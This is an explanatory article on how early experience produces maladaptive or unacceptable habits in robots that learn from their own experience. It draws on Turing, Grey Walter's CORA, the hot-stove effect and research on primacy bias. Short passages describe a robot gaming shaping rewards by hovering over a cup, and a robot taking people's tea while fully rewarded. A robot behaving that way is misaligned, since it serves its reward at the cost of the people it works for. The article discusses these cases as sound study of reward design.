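# Early experience and maladaptive behaviour in robots that learn from their own experience

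## Robots that learn from their own experience

A developmental robot is designed to acquire skills and habits step by step, by interacting with objects and people. It starts with a body, some sensors and a rule for learning, and much of what it can do later depends on what happens to it. A conventional factory robot, by contrast, repeats the motions an engineer programmed, without changing them.

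A robot that learns from its own experience can also learn badly. Its early experience, meaning the first interactions it learns from before its habits have settled, may be unrepresentative or unlucky. The resulting habits may serve it poorly later, or the people around it may not accept them. Few researchers have tested this on physical robots, and much of the evidence comes from simulated agents and language models.

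An imaginary household robot can serve as an example. It has wheels, one arm and a camera, and its job is to collect used cups from a family's home and put them in the dishwasher. It has to learn which grip to use, which route to take and when to enter a room by doing the job.

### From the child machine to developmental robotics

Before the field existed, Turing (1950) proposed that engineers write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to simulate an adult mind. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state, its education, and other experience that would not be called education. The cup robot is educated when the family shows it where the dishwasher is, and it gains other experience when the cat jumps on its arm.

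Turing's child machine would learn partly from punishment and reward signals, which make the events just before them less or more likely to recur, respectively. He added that these definitions do not presuppose that the machine has feelings. He also pointed out that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as orders in a symbolic language.

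Turing described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". He supposed that very many behaviours would do so, and recommended making the search partly random. He expected the teacher to stay largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. He presented this as practical advice, but it implies that chance and circumstance decide which behaviour the machine settles on, and that the teacher may not find out which until later.

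The philosopher Proudfoot recounts in *Child machines* that Turing designed a machine with an incomplete program, in which a "pleasure" stimulus made a tentative line permanent and a "pain" stimulus cancelled it. His method included letting the machine run under continuous pain, and it learned so slowly that he called the result disappointing. He also considered a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He noted that the danger to ordinary citizens would be serious, and dropped the plan as too slow and impracticable.

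Rodney Brooks revived the embodied version in the 1990s with Cog, a robot torso with arms, cameras and microphones that many different people helped to train. When Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) surveyed the field in *Developmental robotics*, it had two aims: to test theories of infant development by building them into robots, and to build better robots by borrowing from development. They stressed that later skills rest on earlier ones. An infant must control its gaze and head and steady its trunk before it can master reaching, and each step constrains the next. If robots develop in the same way, a flaw in an early skill could spread to whatever depends on it. However, Lungarella and colleagues also report the hypothesis that one early limit, a newborn's poor eyesight, helps it by reducing the information it has to handle.

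In *How to Grow a Robot*, Lee describes taking the iCub, a humanoid robot, from newborn helplessness to abilities like those of a nine-month-old, an unusually long span of development for the field. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) observes that researchers have typically demonstrated exploration, retention of skills and social learning separately and over short periods. No robot has yet gone through a complete childhood whose outcome researchers could study.

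### The learning loop

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The cup robot repeats the same four steps.

1. It observes. The camera supplies an image, and sensors report the position of the joints and the pressure on the gripper.
2. It acts. The policy, which is the rule (usually a neural network) by which the robot chooses its actions, turns the observation into a movement.
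3. It receives a reward, a number that comes after acting and that the robot tries to increase over time. Here the makers have set it at 1 when a cup lands in the dishwasher and 0 otherwise.
4. It updates the policy. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.

The quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is the expected sum of rewards,

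$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cup that reaches the dishwasher ten steps from now is worth about 0.35.

A reward given only at the end of a task is simple, but hard for a robot to reach by chance. The robot's makers could add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for each second the gripper spends close to a cup. *Physical AI* cautions that such rewards may produce unintended behaviour if they are badly designed. For example, the robot could hover over one cup and keep collecting rewards without finishing the task.

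Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn about them. The idea descends from Turing's random element. The replay buffer stores past experiences, which the algorithm uses repeatedly to train the robot. *RL Token* (2026) presents a method for refining robot models that already have some training, and its algorithm learns from stored experience regardless of which policy produced it. Experience from a robot's clumsy first week can therefore keep shaping its behaviour long after it has become more skilled.

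*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) describes an experiment that ran this loop, in simulation only. The virtual robot resembled a small truck crane and had a camera of 16 by 16 pixels and 16 touch sensors. In each episode it heard a command, such as to push a red pillar to the left, and had 30 steps to carry it out for a reward. It then trained on a random batch of 32 episodes. A "tutor" voice also told it which goal it had just achieved, even when that was not the one commanded. This feedback comes close to the extra channel Turing asked for.

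The experimenters varied the robots' curiosity, an extra reward for actions whose results informed the robot's internal model. They trained the robots on 60 of 180 possible commands and tested them on the rest. After 60,000 rounds of training, the most curious robots succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the untrained commands, and robots without curiosity on 41 per cent. After twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8 per cent. Weak exploration slowed their learning but reduced their final competence only a little. This is only partly reassuring for robots in homes, where new situations are not guaranteed. In the experiment, each episode began with objects in new random positions, so the robots met new situations whatever they did.

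### Where the data come from

Suppose the makers had taken another route: they had people steer the arm by remote control through thousands of cup collections, recorded everything, and trained the policy to copy it. Engineers call this behavioural cloning. The algorithm looks for the policy that gives the highest value to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

that is, the policy that makes the demonstrators' actions $a_i$ most probable in the situations $s_i$ where they took them. The $N$ recorded pairs exist before training begins. The makers can sample them, count how many involve china and how many plastic, and throw out the bad ones. Nothing the policy does will change them.

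The difference is entirely in the subscript $\pi$ on the average in the formula for $J$. It means that the average is taken over whatever happens when the robot follows its own policy, so the data change when the policy changes.

An early error can persist because it keeps the robot from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Suppose a robot can lift a cup by the handle, which works nine times in ten, or by the rim, which works six times in ten. The first handle it tries is wet and slips, so its record for handles is zero out of one, while its record for rims soon settles near six in ten. If it always chooses the grip with the better record, it will never try a handle again. Its estimate for handles will stay badly wrong, even though it could correct it by trying the other cups in the house.

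The robot can correct this by exploring, which here means occasionally trying the handle again. If it does so once in every twenty pick-ups, it will make two more attempts in about forty pick-ups. If both succeed, the handle's record rises to two out of three, which is better than the rim's. A neural network doesn't keep a separate success count for each grip, and what it learns about one grip can change what it has learned about the other, sometimes helpfully. But the robot still can't learn directly from attempts it doesn't make.

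*Physical AI* concludes that large-scale random exploration in the physical world is generally impractical because of slow interactions, expensive resets, wear and safety risks. Smooth performance can also limit learning. A robot may hold one pose perfectly while learning almost nothing about how its moving parts affect one another.

If a robot that copies demonstrations slightly misjudges where a cup is, the error can bring it into situations the demonstrators never faced, where it makes further errors. One standard remedy is to let the robot run, have a person supply the right action in the situations it reaches, and add those corrections to the dataset. Without them, the robot repeats its mistakes without learning from them, whereas a robot that learns from its own experience includes its mistakes in its training data.

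Nobody can inspect all the data a robot will learn from beforehand, because most of the data do not exist yet. Developers can still screen, either by checking experiences before the robot learns from them or by checking the learned behaviour before release. If the robot goes on learning in a kitchen, they would have to keep checking as new experiences come in.

### Habits that fail the robot and habits that people reject

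Maladaptive behaviour is learned behaviour that works against the robot's own goals, meaning the reward its makers defined. For example, a household robot that has learned to grip cups by the rim may miss four times in ten and have to try again. It then clears fewer cups in an evening than it could, although the family may never notice.

Unacceptable behaviour is behaviour that the people around the robot reject, whether or not it serves the robot's goals. Suppose the family leaves early each morning during the robot's first week, so every cup it finds has been abandoned. It learns to collect any cup on a table. On Saturday it takes half-full mugs of tea from beside the people drinking them, and receives a reward of 1 for each mug that reaches the dishwasher. The robot is performing perfectly by the only measure it has, but the family wants it switched off.

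A robot's habit can both go unrewarded and cause damage. If the first cups a robot handled were all plastic beakers, a crushing grip would have worked well. The same grip breaks a china cup and earns no reward.

More varied experience, with some exploration, may be enough to correct a habit that is only maladaptive, because the reward already favours the right behaviour. The tea-snatching robot needs a different remedy, since more practice under the same reward would make it quicker at taking the tea. Someone has to change what it is rewarded for, let the people who object give it feedback, or arrange its early weeks so that it meets people who are still drinking. Arranging a robot's experiences and rewards so that it learns wanted behaviour is called shaping.

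The distinction between competence and conduct also limits what an experiment can show. A drop in a simulated robot's score is evidence of lost competence but provides little evidence about conduct. Judgements of conduct also depend on the observer. A canteen manager might welcome a robot that clears tables so briskly, even if other people would object.

### What "early" can mean

Writers on the subject use "early" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

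In the simplest sense, a robot's early experience is whatever it experiences first. An experimenter could test whether order matters by giving two identical robots the same hundred evenings in a different order and seeing whether they end up different. One effect of early experience in this sense is primacy bias, a learning agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences and so learn less from later ones.

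The claim that a robot has a critical period is stronger. It means that experience during a limited early phase has larger and more lasting effects than the same experience would have later. A designer could create such a phase by making each update to the policy smaller as the robot gets older. The damage from the wet handle does not depend on a critical period, because it would have been the same in the tenth month if the robot had never tried a handle before.

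"Early" can also mean before release to users, but the release date has no fixed relation to the robot's stage of learning. A robot may have made a million simulated attempts before it leaves the factory, so its first evening with a family comes late in its history. Release matters because it changes who can intervene. The maker controls what the robot encounters before release, and the household mostly controls it afterwards.

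### How developers train robots in 2026

Few robots now start as blank as the notebook to which Turing compared a child's brain. *Physical AI* describes the usual training order for robots that handle objects. Developers first train a large model on a fixed mix of data, including images with text, videos of people and recorded robot movements. They then tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. If they also use reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts, it comes after this tuning, often in batches with checks between them. *RL Token* follows this order, starting with a type of model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

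Most robots stop learning before they are delivered. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe policies that developers train once, on up to a million recorded movements from dozens of robots, and then freeze at deployment. Exceptions include π*0.6, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that improves from its own experience in deployment.

A cup robot built today would therefore probably be able to hold a cup by its handle from the start, and one bad experience with a wet cup would be unlikely to make it avoid handles permanently. Thousands of hours of other people's demonstrations may teach it to recognise and lift a mug, but not to tell when this particular family has finished their tea.

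## Grey Walter's conditioning machine and avoidance that is never retested

Around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, who was in charge of physiology at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, designed a machine that could learn from experience. He had already built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. They steered towards moderate light, veered away from very bright light and turned aside when their shells touched something. They could not learn, so repeated collisions did not change how they responded. For their successor Walter designed a learning circuit, the Conditioned Reflex Analogue, or CORA.

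### A whistle that stood for light or for a collision

Walter modelled CORA on the work of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist whose dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a bell that had regularly preceded their food. In this process, called classical conditioning, the experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral stimulus just before one that already produces a response, until the neutral stimulus produces the response on its own.

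A tortoise already approached light and backed away from a touch on its shell. Walter used a whistle as the neutral stimulus. Boden explains in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that a tortoise with CORA would learn to approach at the whistle if the whistle had often come just before a flash of light, and to move away if it had often come just before a collision. Two identical machines with different histories could therefore respond to the same sound in opposite ways.

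CORA detected signals that arrived together on separate channels. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor*, it often needed 10 to 20 of these coincidences before it linked the whistle to the response. In a 1963 article, Walter described the memory as a circuit that began to oscillate only when the association passed a threshold of significance. The oscillation died away slowly unless further pairings renewed it. Because of the threshold, one unlucky coincidence could not create a habit, a protection that the cup robot lacked when it gave up on handles after a single wet one.

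Walter described training a moving model that had to get round a stool in the middle of the floor to reach its "food", a lit hutch. He blew a police whistle and kicked the machine, and after about a dozen repetitions it dodged whenever he blew the whistle. He then took the stool away. At the next whistle the machine still swerved before finding its way to the hutch. The detour was harmless, but it was a small case of maladaptive behaviour because the machine was avoiding an obstacle that no longer existed.

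### Conflicting signals and Walter's remedies

Walter next tried to teach the machine two meanings at once. A British police whistle sounds two notes together, and blocking one of its slots leaves a single note. He gave the machine two tuned circuits, one for each note. He planned to sound one note before an obstacle and the other before the light that stood for food.

The machine did not separate the two signals well enough. In one account, Walter recalled that giving both notes was almost always disastrous. The machine went to the dark side of the room, hovered there for five minutes, stopped responding to stimulation and ran round in circles. In a 1972 account, he said the food note alone made it dodge and dither for minutes. The accounts differ on which sound caused the trouble, but in both the machine wandered instead of going to its food.

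Walter called this behaviour neurotic and compared it to an anxiety conflict in a patient. He had not intended it and suggested that it was an emergent property, one that arises from the interaction of simple parts. In terms of the circuit, the machine had learned one link that led to approach and another that led to avoidance, and a sound it could not distinguish clearly could activate both. Neither description is a reason to think the machine felt anxious.

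Both accounts are also anecdotes about one machine, and Walter gave no success rate more precise than "almost always". His descriptions need some caution too. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland compared surviving photographs of the earlier tortoises with Walter's published claims and found that a tortoise photographed at a mirror moved quite differently from the "mirror dance" Walter had described.

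Walter named three remedies: rest, shock and surgery. For rest, he left the machine alone in the dark until the effects had died down, after which it found its way home. Shock meant turning the circuits off and starting again. Surgery meant cutting out the learning circuit, which he considered the most satisfactory for his purpose.

Each remedy has a drawback if a robot is to keep learning. Rest works only if bad associations fade by themselves, as CORA's did. Turning the circuits off clears useful associations along with harmful ones, a problem shared by the resets researchers have tried on neural networks. Surgery stops the bad habit but also stops the learning. None of these remedies taught the machine to tell the notes apart, which was the original problem. Walter might have done better by using two sounds that differed more, or by checking that the machine responded correctly to one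 before he introduced the other.

### Whether CORA ever moved

Writers disagree about whether Walter ever put CORA inside a moving tortoise. Boden describes it as a static box on the workbench. She says Walter connected it to the circuitry of a moving tortoise but never built it into one, though he may have intended to. IEEE Spectrum treats the learning model, which Walter named *Machina docilis*, as a real experimental tortoise. The Science Museum Group's *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, ‘CORA’, England, 1950-1953* records a surviving example of CORA, 33 by 23 by 31 centimetres, which the engineer W. J. "Bunny" Warren built to Walter's design.

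Walter's own words suggest that the machine moved, since he could hardly have kicked a box on a bench around a stool. The journalist Chapman Pincher, reporting from a conference in Paris in January 1951, described Cora as a red-and-black tortoise on a tricycle undercarriage. That August, Walter presented *Machina docilis* in *A Machine that Learns*, published in Scientific American. Holland also reproduces notes from about 1960 in which Walter wrote that the ordinary tortoise could not learn from experience "though another similar model can".

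No learning tortoise survives, but that proves little, because Elmer and Elsie also appear to have been taken apart for parts in 1951. The main published source on the tortoises, *The Living Brain* (1953), is weaker evidence than a laboratory record. Holland cites Walter's son, who said that Walter's father wrote the book from Walter's notes and conversations. It seems most likely that a moving version of the conditioning machine existed briefly, but the documents do not settle the question.

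An experimenter decides which signals reach a learning circuit on a bench, but a robot that moves partly controls what it senses next. If it leaves whenever it hears a whistle, it misses the chance to find out that the whistle has become harmless.

### Extinction, and a robot model that lacked it

Extinction is the fading of a learned association when the events it links stop occurring together. If the bell rings repeatedly without food, the dog gradually stops salivating. Stewart (2000), in *Learning in Artificial Life*, notes that the animal responds to the bell again after a rest in which neither bell nor food appears, an effect psychologists call spontaneous recovery. If a robot's learning had the same feature, a bad habit could appear to be gone when tested straight after retraining, but return later.

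IEEE Spectrum reports that CORA dropped the link between whistle and light if the operator kept whistling without showing the light. This kind of fading can also erase a link to a real danger. Suppose a whistle reliably signals a stool ahead. The machine dodges when it hears the whistle, so no collision renews the association. Eventually the association fades and the machine hits the stool. The circuit receives the same signals, a whistle and no bump, whether the danger has gone or the avoidance is working.

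Distributed Adaptive Control, a robot-learning model from the University of Zurich, had the opposite fault. A robot running it starts with a reflex that turns it away after a collision, and has range sensors that respond to nearby walls. As the robot bumps into things, the model strengthens the links between range readings and collisions until a range reading alone makes the robot turn. Stewart rebuilt the model in simulation, using the Quake 2 video game engine, and tested whether it could unlearn.

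In the first test, Stewart trained the agent by activating two sensors together, then repeatedly activated only the one that had come to predict the other. The agent's response stayed constant. In the second, he trained the agent to recognise that it was near a wall and applied the same extinction procedure, but again no extinction occurred. Stewart set the sensor values directly in the first test, so the agent could not avoid the contrary evidence by moving away, yet it still did not unlearn the association.

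The learning rule explains the failure. For one range sensor and one collision sensor, it is

$$v = wu + c, \qquad \Delta w = n\,v\,(u - wv)$$

where $u$ is the range reading, $c$ is the signal from an actual collision, $w$ is the strength of the learned link, and $n$ is the learning rate. The quantity $v$ adds the predicted collision, $wu$, to the real one. When collisions stop, $c$ is zero, and the change in the link becomes

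$$\Delta w = n\,u^2\,(w - w^3)$$

For any link strength between 0 and 1 this is positive, so the link grows although the robot is hitting nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, a range reading of 1 and an initial link strength of 0.2, the first update raises the link to about 0.22. It exceeds 0.5, the response threshold in Stewart's experiments, after 11 updates and 0.9 after 24, and it settles at 1. The rule does not distinguish a collision that happened from one that the model predicted, and Stewart describes the agent as hallucinating collisions and learning from the hallucinations.

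According to Stewart, adding a gradual decay to the links would not solve this unless the decay were strong enough to prevent learning altogether. The same defect stopped the agent from narrowing an association. Stewart taught it to respond in a corridor 70 units wide, then ran it through a corridor 140 units wide where the signal never came. After 100 repetitions, it still did not distinguish between the two corridors. A robot with this defect that had learned to avoid one boisterous child might keep avoiding everyone of similar height.

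Stewart's results show a simulated agent losing competence. The algebra covers only a single pair of sensors, and as Stewart acknowledges, the model was never meant to be a complete account of conditioning. The fault is also specific to the model's learning rule. A rule that compared each prediction with what happened would weaken the link after every harmless encounter, provided the robot had such encounters.

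### The hot-stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot-stove effect after this kind of learning in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, a paper about people and organisations. Observers often attribute a reluctance to take risks or to change to a person's character or a firm's culture. Denrell and March explored another explanation, that the reluctance comes from ordinary learning from experience.

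A learner that repeats what went well and drops what went badly can make the same mistake the cup robot made with handles. If a bad option happens to go well, however, the learner repeats it and soon discovers that it is bad. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

Denrell also extended the theory to learners who choose an option less often instead of giving it up. The bias remains. Suppose, for example, that many robots try an action that gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, so that its true average value is 0.4. Each robot estimates the value by averaging its own results. Robots that succeed on the first try make nine more attempts, and robots that fail make only one more. The estimates average 0.46 in the first group and −0.3 in the second. Since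 70 per cent of robots are in the first group, the overall average is about 0.23, a little over half the true value. If the robots that failed on the first try never tried again, it would be about 0.02.

Each robot has averaged its results correctly, but the unlucky ones have stopped collecting results too soon. Denrell found that most Bayesian learners, which revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability, have a similar bias and underestimate the value of an option.

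The psychologists Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied such errors in experiments with people. They used the term "learning trap" for a false belief that remains stable even after extensive experience. A household robot that has stopped going into the kitchen may complete thousands of journeys in a year and learn nothing about that room, and its hours in service would not reveal this.

### A robot that stops approaching people

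The effect of bad luck at the start can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose the cup robot can approach a person to ask for an empty cup. With probability 0.7 the person hands one over and the robot receives a reward of +1. With probability 0.3 the person pushes the robot away and the reward is −1. The reward for staying away is 0. The robot keeps a running total that starts at 0, and it permanently stops approaching people as soon as the total reaches −1.

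On average an approach is worth 0.4, so the robot ought to continue. Let $s$ be the probability that its total ever falls one point below its present level. The next approach fails with probability 0.3, and the total has then fallen by one point. It succeeds with probability 0.7, and the total must then fall by two points, first back to where it was and then one lower. Each of those one-point falls has probability $s$, because the robot faces the same odds at every level. Therefore

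$$s = 0.3 + 0.7s^2$$

which rearranges to $(1-s)(0.3-0.7s)=0$. The two solutions are 1 and 0.3/0.7. If $s$ were 1, the total would be certain to fall one point below any level it reached, then another, and so on without limit. That is impossible when the average approach adds 0.4. So $s$ is 0.3/0.7, or about 43 per cent.

Almost all of the risk that a robot will stop approaching comes at the beginning. Thirty per cent of robots stop after their first approach, and about 36 per cent have stopped by the third. A robot that is still approaching after its first few encounters has usually built up a total that protects it from later bad luck. As with the wet handle, early failures do more damage only because they happen while the total is near zero, so no critical period is needed to explain their effect.

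Walter wrote in 1963 that even simple learning machines built to a close specification differ from one another, and that experience tends to amplify the differences. In this example, two robots with identical programs can end up behaving in opposite ways for as long as they operate because one person was in a bad mood on the first morning.

The makers can reduce the risk through shaping. Suppose they arrange for the first $k$ approaches to succeed, perhaps by asking friendly volunteers to have cups ready. The total then stands at $k$ and must fall by $k+1$ points before the robot stops. The probability of that is

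$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^{k+1}$$

| Arranged successes | Chance that the robot eventually stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 3.4% |

Three good experiences cut the risk by more than nine tenths, but they also make the robot slower to learn when people do not want it near them. If an approach instead succeeds with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.7, the total falls by 0.4 per approach on average, and the robot is certain to stop eventually. Without arranged successes, it makes an average of 2.5 approaches before stopping. After three arranged successes, it makes an average of 10 more, of which 7 are unwelcome. Makers who protect a robot from early discouragement therefore need to be confident that the behaviour they are encouraging is good.

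The example also treats people's reactions as independent, but a family that has pushed the robot away once may do so more readily the next time. And a robot controlled by a neural network doesn't simply add up points. It might connect the good results with the volunteers' faces or the room where they stood, in which case the arranged successes would give it little protection elsewhere.

### What random retrying changes, and what it costs

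Under a different stopping rule, a robot whose total is below zero still approaches on one in every twenty opportunities, chosen at random. The original odds apply again, so each approach adds 0.4 on average. A robot at −1 needs an average of 2.5 retries to get back to 0, which takes about 50 opportunities. It then approaches people freely again.

The robot may relapse, with the same 43 per cent chance each time its total returns to 0. But the total tends to rise in the long run, so the relapses eventually end. Occasional retrying therefore reduces the chance of permanent avoidance from 43 per cent to zero, but a robot with one opportunity a day would still take about seven weeks to recover from a single bad morning.

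During an average recovery, 0.75 of the 2.5 retries are unwelcome to the people approached, which may be acceptable if the worst outcome is mild annoyance. Retrying does more harm when the robot was right to stop. With the odds reversed, a robot that retries at one in twenty makes about 50 approaches in 1,000 opportunities, and 35 of them are unwelcome. Retrying at one in 200 would reduce the unwelcome approaches to three or four, but the unlucky robot from the original example would then need about 500 opportunities to recover.

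A reward of −1 also doesn't show how bad a failure was, since the robot might receive it when a person frowns or when a person steps back and falls. If the cup robot retries a handle, the worst likely result is a broken cup, but if it retries an approach at random, it may approach someone carrying a pan of hot water.

Developers could choose when to retest the avoided action, and do so with a willing adult, at low speed and with someone ready to stop the robot. This would supply the missing evidence at less risk, as long as the test resembled the situations the robot avoids. However, somebody would first have to notice the avoidance. People who complain when a robot bumps into them may not complain when it keeps away, so developers would need to look for actions the robot has stopped taking.

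### When the robot overrates an action

A robot normally finds out when it has overrated an action, because it keeps choosing that action. Suppose a robot starts reaching round people from behind to take their cups. This goes well with probability 0.3 and badly with probability 0.7, but the first two attempts both succeed. The action's total is then +2 and must fall by three points before the robot stops. This is certain to happen eventually, and takes 7.5 further attempts on average. The error is therefore temporary, although about five of those attempts will have gone badly.

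This correction happens only if the harm lowers the recorded reward. Suppose half of the people who object say nothing, and the robot records silence as success. It then records success with probability 0.65 and failure with probability 0.35, so an action with a true average value of −0.4 appears to be worth +0.3. Starting from +2, the chance that the robot ever stops is $(0.35/0.65)^3$, or about 16 per cent. The other 84 per cent continue indefinitely, although seven in ten of their attempts are unwelcome.

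If no objection affects a robot's reward, as with the robot that took half-full mugs of tea, nothing in its experience will make it stop.

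## Reinforcement learning agents that overfit their first experiences

A robot that stops picking up cups by the handle never collects the evidence that would correct it. A learning agent can also fail to learn from such evidence when it is already in its replay buffer. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) identified this failure in simulated agents controlled by neural networks and named it primacy bias. The agents' networks overfitted their first experiences, matching the details of a few early examples so closely that they learned poorly from later ones.

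### A simulated quadruped that never recovered

The agent controlled a four-legged body in a physics simulator and received a reward for running. It learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) and a critic that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. By default, SAC updates both once for every step the agent takes.

Nikishin and colleagues let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times using only those points, and then resumed normal training. In their 10 runs, the agent had not recovered after almost a million new data points. By then the first 100 made up about one ten-thousandth of its stored experience.

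Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system would train for so long on so little data. But an agent that made nine updates per step throughout its training also performed poorly on the same task. When the researchers gave this agent's replay buffer to an untrained copy, the copy improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance.

This result indicates that the fault lay in the learner rather than in its data. Both agents used the same algorithm and settings, and the copy started with the data on which the original had failed. If those data had been too poor to teach running, the copy should have struggled too. But the original began by training on a handful of steps and received the rest gradually, whereas the copy could draw on the whole buffer from its first update.

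Nikishin and colleagues found similar evidence in a simulated pole-balancing task. An agent that learned from images scored almost nothing, yet its buffer contained successes from exploration that it had not learned from, with the goal reached in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. By contrast, a new network trained on the buffer of the cup robot that avoids handles would have no successes with handles to learn from.

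### Why early experience has so much influence

An algorithm with a replay buffer usually draws past experiences at random, with an equal chance for each. The early ones still get more use in total, because they have been in the buffer longer and it held few others at first. If the algorithm draws $\beta$ experiences after each step, each of the $s$ experiences in the buffer at step $s$ can expect $\beta/s$ draws. By step $N$, the experience from step $t$ can expect

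$$\mathbb{E}[n_t]=\beta\sum_{s=t}^{N}\frac{1}{s}\approx\beta\ln\frac{N}{t-1}$$

draws, where the approximation holds well once $t$ is large. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, proved limits on how far the sum can depart from the logarithm. If the cup robot replays 32 experiences after every pick-up, then after 1,000 pick-ups it has replayed the first about 240 times, the 501st about 22 times and the 901st about three times.

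Heavy use of old data would matter less if the network could still change easily. Many networks instead suffer loss of plasticity, a decline in their ability to learn from new data. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity by giving a network a new fitting task and recording how much of its error it could remove in a fixed number of updates:

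$$\mathcal{P}=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

A network that cuts its error from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8, while one that cuts it only to 0.4 has a plasticity of 0.2. The simulated agents lost the most plasticity early in training.

One candidate cause is growth in the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use an "effective learning rate" that takes the size of the weights into account. For ordinary gradient descent, in a network whose output stays the same when all its weights grow in proportion, it is

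$$\tilde{\eta}=\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate the programmer sets and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size during training, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter, and new data change the network's behaviour less.

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that recent work has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and towards measurable properties, such as weight growth and "dead" neurons. Bordne and Biedenkapp discuss research that instead attributes the problem to the critic, which learns partly from its own predictions and can produce greatly inflated estimates early on. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) stresses that each round of training starts from the weights left by the previous round.

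Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, conclude that the precise cause of lost plasticity remains unknown, because every proposed sign of it has counterexamples. The quadruped experiments are therefore good evidence that early training can do lasting damage, but weaker evidence about how it does so.

A poor policy can make the problem worse by collecting poor data, as when a quadruped keeps falling over and records mostly falls. In the experiment with the untrained copy, however, the failing agent's data were good enough to learn from, so poor data can't have been the main obstacle.

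### Resetting the network

Nikishin and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, which they called resetting:

1. Train the agent normally for a fixed number of steps.
2. Replace the weights in the last few layers of its networks, or in the whole of them, with new random values.
3. Keep the replay buffer.
4. Resume acting and training as before.

A reset network performs badly at first, but it has a large and varied buffer to learn from. When the researchers periodically emptied the buffer as well as resetting the network, performance suffered badly.

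They tested resets with three algorithms. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. The Atari scores use a different scale from the others.

| Algorithm and task | What the researchers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, simulated bodies, from physical measurements | Whole network, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
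| DrQ, simulated bodies, from images | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |
| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |

Each score comes from the best of several settings. For SAC, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were 389 to 609 without resets and 549 to 753 with them. These intervals overlap, so the size of SAC's gain is uncertain, but all three algorithms improved by a quarter or more.

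The benefit of resets depended heavily on the replay ratio, the number of updates per step. At a ratio of 32, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs, SAC already succeeded consistently without resets, and resets only caused drops in performance from which it recovered within a few thousand steps.

Maheshwari and colleagues later trained SAC on the same quadruped task that Nikishin and colleagues had used. Without resets, increasing the number of updates per step from one to four lowered the agent's average score over the whole of training from 377 to 241. When the researchers regularly reset the agent's network, the same increase raised the score from 568 to 687.

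Physical robots are slow and wear out, so their makers have a strong reason to use a high replay ratio. But these agents showed the strongest primacy bias when they heavily reused a small amount of data.

### Critical periods in image classifiers

The quadruped experiments do not establish a critical period, because they do not compare the same treatment at an early and a late stage. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) made that comparison in networks that learned to classify small photographs. Biologists had already described critical periods in animals, including kittens and dogs.

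To imitate a cataract, Achille and colleagues blurred each picture by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They trained a network on the blurred pictures, then on clear ones for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on clear pictures, and its final error was up to three times as high.

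They also blurred the pictures for 40 epochs at different points in training. Blur did the most damage around epoch 30 and had little or no effect when introduced much later. This critical period also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so shrinking updates do not explain it.

The kind of disturbance mattered as well as its timing. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling their labels left no lasting damage, and replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred pictures that photographs contain no fine detail. If this carried over to the cup robot, a month with a greasy camera lens could do more lasting harm than a month with the lens cap on.

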